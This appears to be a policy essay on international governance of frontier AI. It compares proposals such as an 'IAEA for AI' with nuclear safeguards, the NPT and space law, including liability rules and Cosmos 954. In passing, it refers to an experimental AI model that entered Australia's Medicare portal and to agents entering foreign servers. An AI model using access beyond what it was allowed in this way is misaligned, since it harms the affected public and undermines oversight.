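A regime to secure frontier models would be more effective if it started with the two main host states, because waiting for all the others would leave the largest risks uncovered for years. Letting other states receive warnings and join later would make it more legitimate. Capacity-building favours broader membership, because a small group would exclude the states that need help.

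Bilateral cooperation can also prepare for a wider agreement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 November 2026, commits the two governments to explore sharing their methods for testing and evaluating AI. They don't need a treaty for this, and a larger group could later adopt the methods they have tried. The danger is that several groups develop incompatible methods and their members stay loyal to them.

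### The case for national regulation

The United States has the clearest objection to a global regime. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "sovereign nations", the companies that build AI and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear" would secure a prosperous future, and that a global regulator would not. He said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and told the other members, "You should do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly, but not an international agency.

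Kratsios also argued that his government was already acting. It had worked with frontier laboratories on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software, and clarified how existing criminal law applies. The administration wants to preserve what he called "permissionless innovation", and Trump believes the United States must stay ahead of China. Kratsios held this position before the incidents of 2026. He had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

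Some people who want much stricter rules also prefer national and European law to a global treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable for damage. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. His argument is harder for supporters of a treaty to dismiss because it does not depend on trusting the companies or fearing a global regulator.

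Lawrence Wong pointed out in support of the Call that AI's risks cross borders, which is a good reply to the argument from democracy. Australian voters can replace a government that buys faulty welfare software, but they have no say over how a Californian company supervises an experimental agent. Regulating for its own people does not help Australia much if the danger begins on a server in another country.

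National regulation can also replace a treaty only if it exists. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that this is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. If the United States required developers to secure their models and report incidents, other countries would have less reason to ask for an international body. But the federal government has mostly chosen not to impose such requirements, so the countries being asked to rely on American regulation have little to rely on.

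The American position also leaves more room for agreements than its language suggests. The United States leads Pax Silica, and 34 other nations signed its joint statement on AI and economic growth in June. It has also promised China, its main rival, a channel for AI incidents, so it would find it hard to argue that a similar arrangement with Australia or Canada threatened its sovereignty.

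## Comparison with nuclear governance

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority far more powerful than the global regulator that Kratsios rejected eighty years later. It would have controlled every dangerous nuclear plant, including American ones, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and today's nuclear regime developed slowly from a much more modest agency. That agency is now one of the most common models in proposals for governing AI.

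### The Baruch Plan

The American plan began as a March 1946 report for the State Department, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the committee behind it. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants assumed inspections would not be enough to stop states from building bombs, so they wanted a UN authority to own all uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

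Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto in the Security Council, and he left most mining to private companies. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

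The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, national law would set the penalties for violations, and the veto would remain. Ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the negotiations.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Any sequence of steps left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to Stalin a threat to Soviet security. Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept these risks. American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset larger Soviet forces in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.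 Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and his scientists tested one in August 1949. The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to the review, a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan to pace AI while keeping advanced chips from China has this problem. However, the United States and China both have strong AI developers, so they could take each step of an agreement at the same time. That was much harder in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons to dismantle.

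The plan's failure also weakens a common argument that states will not regulate AI until it causes a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Sixteen months after the bombing, the danger was obvious to everyone, but the two leading powers still could not agree. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

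### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Eighty-one states approved its statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023). Unlike the authority Baruch had proposed, it left nuclear plants in national hands. At first its inspectors could check only the plants and materials that states had agreed to place under its supervision.

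The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the IAEA a much larger job. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and could keep them. They promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA checks on all their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

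For many governments, the Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles a stag hunt, because they would be content without a bomb as long as their neighbours have none. Such states need reliable assurance about their neighbours more than they need threats. But the bargain is unequal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that states without nuclear weapons have little power to contest how others enforce the rules. The paper rates the regime highly on subsidiarity, because the International Atomic Energy Agency handles verification while national governments regulate the safety and security of their own plants.

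The superpowers also had to want the treaty. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like.

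### How safeguards work

The IAEA uses checks called "safeguards" to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the actual plant so they know where material could leave.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

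opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it has only 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. This could be theft, but it could also be residue in the pipes or a measurement error.

The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

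| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Low-enriched uranium, such as most reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting alone can't meet these goals at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also fit tamper-evident seals to containers and install cameras, so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. During inspections they count items, check seals, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories.

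These methods were designed for material a state had declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the agency's board approved in 1997, helps inspectors look for what a state has left out. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make enrichment equipment, and must allow visits at short notice, usually 24 hours. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment or plutonium work long after it has stopped. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but each had to agree to it separately.

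The International Atomic Energy Agency is fairly cheap to run. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to safeguards. It employs about 2,500 people, of whom fewer than 300 are safeguards inspectors. The four largest American technology companies planned capital spending for 2026 of well over a thousand times the agency's budget, so a lack of money is unlikely to prevent a similar inspectorate for AI.

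### South Africa, Iraq, North Korea and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT. It dismantled them as the Cold War ended, joined the treaty in 1991, and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors visited the former weapons sites, compared years of production records with the remaining uranium, and found no sign that any was missing. The regime had not stopped South Africa from building the bombs, but it gave other states good reason to believe they were gone. This was possible because the government wanted to be believed and opened its records.

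Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors who regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. This failure led to the Additional Protocol, forty years after the agency's founding.

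Inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples suggested that there had been several, and it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The agency had detected the false declaration more than a decade before the test, but other states failed to stop the programme.

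*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can't punish a state, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The agency reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018, arguing that the limits were too weak, and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned its commitments.

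By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States later bombed Iranian enrichment sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage observed at the time that bombs were falling even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings. He supports an IAEA for AI, but thinks it could not by itself settle conflicts between states.

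The four cases do not measure the regime's overall success, because they leave out countries that never tried to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb. *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an official history that calls the agency "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years. But the agency's main task was to check states without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers' arms race is a poor test of its work.

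### The superpowers and the 2026 review

The United States and the Soviet Union regulated their own arsenals mostly through agreements with each other. The first START treaty, which took effect in 1994, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed short-notice inspections and let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold a restricted weapon. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic inspections and exchanges of data.

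Russia halted these inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, so a dispute over something other than nuclear arms disrupted the treaty. A US–China agreement on AI could break down in the same way over Taiwan. Russia and the United States said they would keep to New START's numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other to verify this. The treaty expired in February 2026.

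The five-yearly NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as in 2015 and 2022, although negotiators had repeatedly weakened the text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran, while Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) cites disagreement about disarmament.

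The treaty remains in force despite these failures, and the agency can continue its inspections without an agreed review document. But the disputes concern more than Iran. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that states were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. A final document needs every state's consent, so any one state can block it. The next review is due in 2031. An AI treaty that could update its technical rules only by consensus every five years would soon be out of date.

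### How closely AI resembles nuclear technology

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic stakes | Even one old bomb changes a state's position | Value rises with performance; a decisive breakthrough is possible but unproven |
| Dual use | Most reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb | One model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen |
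| Few leading states | Nine have weapons | The United States and China have most of the computing power |
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Developers | Governments built the first bombs and reactors | Private companies lead |
| Civilian use | Supplies less than 10% of the world's energy | Hundreds of millions of people use it every week |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy |
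| Threshold | The physics of a bomb does not change | The compute needed for a given capability falls every year |
| Signature of danger | Radiation, traces of material, test explosions | No agreed measurement |

The first four rows list the main similarities, but some are weaker than they look. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, because smuggled chips reach China, other manufacturers will catch up, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. Brundage thinks the supply of chips is much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, since only one TSMC and one ASML exist. He is probably right about the factories today. But unlike a bomb, which contains its plutonium, a model can be copied without the thousands of chips that trained it. By tracking chips, inspectors can therefore learn a good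 deal about who can train a powerful model, but less about who has one.

States may also be less willing to accept limits on AI than on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after an attack, but that AI has no obvious point beyond which further progress adds little. The superpowers could give up thousands of warheads and still deter each other, whereas a government that gives up a year of AI progress may fear a lasting disadvantage.

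The NPT's bargain is difficult to copy for AI because of AI's civilian uses. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but if it gives up the most capable AI models, it also loses their medical and commercial uses. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. States outside the leading group would depend on that group for access, and many of them already dislike this kind of dependence under the NPT.

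Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than the comparison suggests. IAEA inspectors routinely visit privately owned power stations in Japan, because the Japanese government has accepted safeguards and can require companies to comply. The United States could likewise accept inspections and require OpenAI or Anthropic to comply. Finding qualified inspectors is a bigger problem, because only a few firms know how to build the systems they would have to understand.

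The changing threshold is harder to deal with. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold for decades, and although some critics consider the figure too high, the physics behind it doesn't change. By some estimates, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year. A plutonium threshold falling at that rate would drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years.

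States also do not agree on what a dangerous AI capability looks like. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, whereas no shared definition exists for AI. Other countries can also detect some nuclear accidents. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. An AI agent that enters a foreign server leaves no comparable trace that a neighbouring country could measure.

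### What an "IAEA for AI" would need

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres both supported an AI agency similar to the IAEA in 2023, but it describes the two fields as very different. Governments have since taken up the idea, most prominently in the September 2026 call for a UN institution. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's proposal for a UN-convened agency, which the United States and China would establish in an initial form by 2028.

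An "IAEA for AI" could mean a body that publishes safety standards or one that runs safeguards, since the IAEA does both. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the agency's safety work. According to *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, the agency's safety standards are legally binding on member states only in operations that it assists. An AI agency could publish similar standards fairly soon because no government would have to admit foreign inspectors, but they would do little to reassure a rival who suspected cheating. Hatz reports that Cha also recognises that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

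The IAEA's work on emergencies is another modest precedent. Within five months of Chernobyl, states had negotiated a convention requiring prompt notice of any accident that could spread radiation across borders. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, suggests that an AI body could similarly keep communication channels open in a crisis. A similar duty to notify could have given Australia an earlier warning of the Medicare breach.

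An AI inspectorate would need rules to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how states make commitments under the NPT and the IAEA checks that they keep them. AI has no equivalent treaty. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against creating a broad UN agency without a specific mandate. That warning applies especially to an inspectorate, because inspectors cannot report a violation until states have decided what counts as one.

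The agency would also have to inspect the states that the NPT largely exempts. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily offer some civilian plants for inspection, but the treaty does not require them to put their weapons programmes under safeguards. In AI, the leading states have most of the systems that worry others. START is therefore a closer precedent than the IAEA for inspecting American and Chinese laboratories. *Who watches the watchers* argues that bilateral agreements have tended to include stronger inspection, while broader ones have given members more consultation but less access. It warns that an IAEA for AI could offer most states a seat and a complaints procedure but no real power to verify anything.

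The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception. Any of its 193 members can request a "challenge inspection" of another member, which may not refuse it. The inspection can begin 12 hours after notification, but no member has ever requested one. Governments may agree to strong powers in a large treaty and still hesitate to use them against each other.

The power to search for undeclared sites would matter from the beginning, as Iraq showed, and whistleblowers may not make up for its absence. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Yet outsiders learned of its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989, some 16 years after it began. If each employee had had a 1% chance of speaking out, the programme would have been exposed almost at once, so the real chance must have been far lower, at least in a police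 state.

If inspectors found a violation by the United States or China, reporting it to the Security Council would achieve little, because either country could veto a response. The main penalty would be that the other country stopped complying too. Wasil and colleagues also suggest reserving seats in any new institution for leading AI countries, as the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. This would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but it would also give the states under inspection more influence over the inspectors.

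The weakest objection to using the IAEA as a model is that it has failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that most assessments credit the agency with remarkable success in building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. It also responds to the objection that states disagree about AI risk, arguing that summits and international scientific reports can help build agreement. That is plausible, but the NPT review shows that states can agree on a danger for decades and still argue about who should bear the burden of reducing it.

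Delay is a more serious difficulty. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's opening. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall roughly fiftyfold in that time. The Additional Protocol, which gave the agency its strongest powers, came another 40 years later. Wasil argues that an AI agreement need not be permanent, because even a few decades of compliance could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems. But an AI agency that took as long as the IAEA to gain its strongest powers would use up those decades before it could inspect properly.

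## Comparison with space governance

States agreed on basic rules for outer space much faster than on nuclear inspection. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles in December 1963, and governments turned most of them into a treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. That speed appeals to people who want rules for AI before it becomes more capable, as does the treaty's clause making governments responsible for what private companies do in space.

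### Why space needed common rules

National law mostly applies within a territory, and no state has territory in orbit. A satellite in a low polar orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the planet turns beneath it, so it passes over every country within days. A government could have kept foreign satellites out only by shooting them down, and others could then have shot down its own. No state formally protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which suited the Eisenhower administration because it was planning spy satellites.

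Activities in space could also damage other countries. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The blast put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in orbit damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in keeping bombs out of orbit, where they would have passed over both every day. Neither gave up much by agreeing to keep them out, since missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control.

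### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty sets out principles governing the activities of states. Article I leaves space free for every state to explore and use, and Article II bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of it. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. This ban doesn't cover missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit. The treaty reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes.

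The treaty created no inspection body. States may visit each other's stations on the Moon, but they have no right to examine a satellite, so they rely on their own radar and telescopes, which can track a satellite but can't show what is inside it. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to put in orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

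Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise over private companies. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. The article permits companies to operate there, but their government must authorise and continually supervise them, and it bears international responsibility for their activities as if they were its own. An American company therefore needs a federal licence to launch a rocket.

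### Liability and Cosmos 954

Article VII makes a state liable for damage that its space objects cause to other states. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the article does not explicitly require fault, and that its relationship to Article VI is unclear. States added some detail in the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention).

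If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if it took every precaution. If the object damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object or pays for the launch, or if the launch uses its territory or facility. If several states qualify, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

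Only states can bring claims under the convention, so a person or company that suffers damage needs a government to act for it. If negotiations fail for a year, either side can demand a three-member commission. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that, so a launching state can lose the case and still refuse to pay.

The convention's main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada. Japan's space agency, JAXA, keeps a copy of *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which includes Canada's account of what followed. The Soviet Union gave no warning of the satellite's re-entry and took months to answer urgent questions about the reactor. Canadian teams searched parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan until October and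 found fragments, some of them radioactive enough to kill.

The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million of this, leaving out costs such as personnel and equipment that it would have paid for anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about 21% of the total cost. According to *After the Fall*, the settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability.

Scholars and commentators disagree about what the 1981 settlement proved. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* describes it as the result of the only claim made under the convention so far, and as evidence that the convention worked, though through diplomacy. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* considers the convention a reliable basis for settling disputes, but treats the settlement as a sign that states have not really applied it. Both readings are compatible with the modest conclusion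 that the convention gave Canada a strong legal argument, and that the Soviet Union preferred to pay something rather than contest it.

States have had less success with damage in orbit. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite collided with a working one owned by the American company Iridium, producing about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Neither government brought a claim under the convention. To prove fault, a claimant would have had to show what a careful operator should have done, and no binding traffic rules set that standard.

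### Registers and radio frequencies

A liability rule is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the launching state. Under the Registration Convention, which took effect in 1976, states keep a register of the objects they launch and give the UN each object's date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function. The convention sets no fixed deadline for giving the UN this information, requiring it only "as soon as practicable". The UN document recording the launch of Cosmos 954 appeared nine weeks after the launch, but still in time to help Canada prove its case.

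The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, works to keep satellites from interfering with each other's signals, which can happen when two of them use the same frequency too close together. Before launching, an operator asks its government to file the planned orbit and frequencies with the ITU, which publishes them. Governments with earlier filings can object if they expect interference, and the two sides then negotiate changes. Once they agree, the ITU records the frequencies in a master register, which entitles them to protection from interference by later users.

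The ITU's system for coordinating satellite frequencies works without much enforcement because interference usually hurts both parties. It works less well when a government wants to interfere. In 2024 an ITU board called on Russia to stop disrupting European satellites, but had no way to punish Russia if it refused.

The ITU's first-come, first-served approach also rewards countries and companies that file early. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays over one point on the ground, and in 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed sovereignty over the sections of that orbit above them. Other states rejected the claim, but the ITU later set aside some frequencies and positions for every country. Filing is much cheaper than building satellites, and in 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000. Since 2019 the ITU has required operators of large constellations to launch a tenth of their satellites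 within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all within 14, so that they can't reserve unused capacity indefinitely.

### Where the rules have fallen short

States tried to go further in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which describes the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international regime for mining them once that becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Although mining was decades away, American space enthusiasts campaigned against the agreement because they feared it would stop companies from profiting.

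The Outer Space Treaty also left gaps that became more important as countries learned to destroy satellites. China blew up one of its own weather satellites in 2007, producing more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Article IX required China to consult other states if it had reason to expect harmful interference with their activities, but it didn't. The United States, India and Russia have also destroyed satellites since then. Russia's test in 2021 forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. The United States promised in 2022 to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and 155 countries backed a General Assembly resolution calling for similar commitments. Russia and China voted against it.

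The European Space Agency (ESA), which surveys the resulting debris every year, put the number of tracked objects at about 40,000 (ESA, 2025). *Space Debris Surge Threatens Climate Satellites as Avoidance Maneuvers Accelerate* (Tianjiangshuo, 2026) attributes a newer figure of more than 44,000 to the agency. Surveillance networks cannot track most of the smaller pieces. ESA estimated that more than 1.2 million objects were larger than a centimetre, big enough to cause catastrophic damage.

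Private companies are launching satellites at a record rate. ESA (2026) counted more than 300 launches and 4,000 new satellites and other payloads in 2025. ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) lists roughly 11,600 working satellites in May 2025, more than 7,000 of them in SpaceX's Starlink network. If current trends continue, ESA projects that the long-term risk from debris in low orbit will reach four times its first target for sustainability. Collisions would increase the amount of debris even if launches stopped today.

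The international guidelines on debris, which are not binding, recommend that operators remove satellites from low orbit within 25 years of the end of a mission. Among satellites heavier than a tonne whose missions have ended since 2020, only 57% are on course to meet this limit. The rate for lighter satellites is 86% to 99%, but this is little evidence of the guidelines' influence, because many of them belong to constellations in such low orbits that atmospheric drag would bring them down anyway.

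Governments have turned some of this advice into law through national licensing. In 2022 the US communications regulator shortened the limit to five years for satellites it licenses and for foreign ones that serve the American market. Article VI may therefore have been more useful against debris than any of the treaty's rules about debris, because it ensured that governments already had licences they could attach conditions to.

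### The Artemis Accords

Governments that want new rules for the Moon have mostly stopped seeking a universal treaty. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) lists ten, including transparency, emergency assistance, orbital debris and the use of space resources. The signatories accept that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim, which partly settles the question that caused the Moon Agreement to fail. The principles apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or military satellites.

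Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords in October 2026, according to NASA. The Accords require little of a country without a Moon programme, which helps explain why so many have signed. Signing may also bring benefits, since NASA (2026) has invited every signatory to join work on its planned Moon base. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar station. In ISS Tracker's *Oman signs Artemis Accords* (2026), Mike Gold, who helped develop the Accords at NASA, says that China's project has not added a national partner since 2024.

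Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is following a similar path for AI. Its members' San Francisco Declaration, which Israel signed on 15 November 2026, provides for joint working groups to protect critical technology and stop sensitive knowledge from leaking, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. A group like this can grow quickly without its main rival. That may be good enough for lunar exploration, as long as the two camps keep out of each other's way. The rival's absence is a bigger problem for the security of AI models, because the rival may have the weakest security.

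### If states had to answer for AI developers

A rule for AI modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would require the United States to authorise and continually supervise companies such as OpenAI, including their internal testing. This supervision would have covered the model that entered Australia's Medicare portal. The United States would have to change its policy to adopt such a rule, because the executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing.

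A liability rule would also give governments a financial reason to supervise developers well. Under the ordinary no-harm rule, Australia would have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Under a rule like the Liability Convention's for damage on the ground, it would need to show only that an American model caused the damage. Australia could then ask to be repaid for the investigation and repairs, as Canada did.

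Even partial compensation might change a government's behaviour. In the ten-country example, a precaution that costs 2.5 prevents 1 unit of damage at home and 9 abroad. Suppose the responsible state must pay for only 21% of the foreign damage, the share of its costs that Canada recovered. The precaution then saves the state 1.9 in compensation and 1 in damage at home, or 2.9 in total, so it is worth taking. But if victims can trace only half of the damage to its source, the saving falls to about 2, and the state will not take the precaution.

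The convention's broad definition of a launching state would be useful too. If a Chinese company trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, China and Malaysia could both be liable for the harm it caused. Malaysia would then have a reason to check what companies were doing in its data centres, which would make it harder for them to escape strict rules by moving abroad.

Governments would probably want to limit what their companies had to pay. *International Liability for Damage* explains that states can encourage commercial space activity by insuring operators or covering losses above a fixed sum. American launch companies buy insurance up to a set amount, and the government promises to cover a further layer of claims if Congress approves. A similar arrangement for AI would keep developers in business after a large accident, but it would also make the worst outcomes cheaper for them, which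 would be tolerable only if the government supervised them closely. Open-weight models would be harder to include, because a government can't supervise copies held abroad.

### Agreeing before a capability matures

Advocates of acting early often cite the Outer Space Treaty, but the Moon Agreement also came early and failed. When the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, no state had a base on the Moon or bombs in orbit, so none had to dismantle anything. Governments also did not know who would gain most from space, which put them behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. The treaty's weapons ban required the superpowers to give up something they hardly wanted, whereas the Moon Agreement required potential miners to share profits they hoped to make.

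Timing therefore seems to matter less than how much states think they are giving up. The United States and China are unlikely to forgo more capable AI models, which they already expect to be valuable. They may be more willing to rule out uses that neither wants. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the ban on bombs in orbit, the agreement required them to give up little and would be hard to verify. It could still be useful if it discouraged either side from adopting a dangerous practice out of fear that the other already had.

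### Where the comparison fails

A rocket launch is bright enough for early-warning satellites to detect within moments, and radar can track whatever reaches orbit. A training run produces no comparable signal, even if satellites can see the data centre where it takes place. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* predicts that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides will be very difficult, although it suggests that rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. An AI register would depend on developers to report their own training runs, and other states would find an unreported run much harder to detect than an unregistered satellite.

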